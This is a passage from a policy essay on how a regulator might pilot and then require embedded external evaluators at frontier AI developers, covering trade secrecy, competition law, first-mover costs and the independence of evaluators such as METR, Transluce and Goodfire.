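There are only six or so leading developers, so a regulator can eventually study every one and doesn't need to forecast an average from a sample. The first two can't represent the rest, and choosing them at random would do little to help. The regulator can instead use them mainly to find faults in the contract, the security rules and the reporting form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. If METR can ask four companies the same questions within a month, a regulator could do so too.

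The companies' systems also differ, so an evaluator who is effective at Anthropic might struggle at Google. A rule can deal with this by stating what evaluators must be able to do, such as read a representative sample of staff discussions about safety, whether on Slack or elsewhere. Each company would then show that its arrangement meets the requirement, much as each gas plant has to show that its joints can take the valve.

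Trade secrecy is harder to overcome. Evaluators may need the details a competitor would most want, and companies fear that evaluation staff will take them to a rival. Locked devices, separate teams and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor reduce that risk. These measures don't help the public see the evidence, as METR's November report showed. The best remedy is to give the full report to someone outside the company who can act on it. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers but still belongs to the same organization. A government body would be more independent, but it would need to keep the report secure.

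Competition law makes companies nervous about any agreement with rivals, but the risk here is mostly manageable. If each developer deals with its evaluators separately, and the evaluators publish their results, the companies don't have to exchange secrets. A common standard for access also has little to do with prices. An agreement to release models more slowly, as Amodei would like, is much riskier because cartels limit output too. Companies that want such an agreement should ask the authorities first or ask legislators for a narrow exemption.

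Going first is expensive, and it can make a careful company look dangerous. If only Anthropic has embedded evaluators, the public will read mostly about Anthropic's faults. A fixed deadline for the other developers to follow would shorten that disadvantage. The regulator could also be more lenient about problems that a company finds through the pilot and fixes promptly, as the NRC was with its fire rule, but it would have to end that leniency on time. Going first also lets a company shape the terms that its rivals will later have to accept.

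The most serious objection is that a regulator that learned about embedded evaluators mainly from Anthropic might write a rule that suits Anthropic. Anthropic chose METR, designed the three tiers and decided which information to withhold. It also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture expects to match that, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics compare private evaluators to accountants with conflicts of interest and want governments to regulate instead.

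METR is a better case than the critics suggest, since it takes no money from AI companies and publishes its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It examined part of the February 2026 report and published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can compare them. Goodfire is a worse case because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. One nonprofit's good character is also a weak basis for a rule that will apply to many evaluators.

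The regulator can protect itself by piloting at two companies that disagree about the terms, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. It should choose the evaluators, pay them from a fee on all the developers, and publish any dissent. If a dissent had been published early, other plants might have known that the smoke-detector credit from the NRC's fire-protection pilot was inflated.
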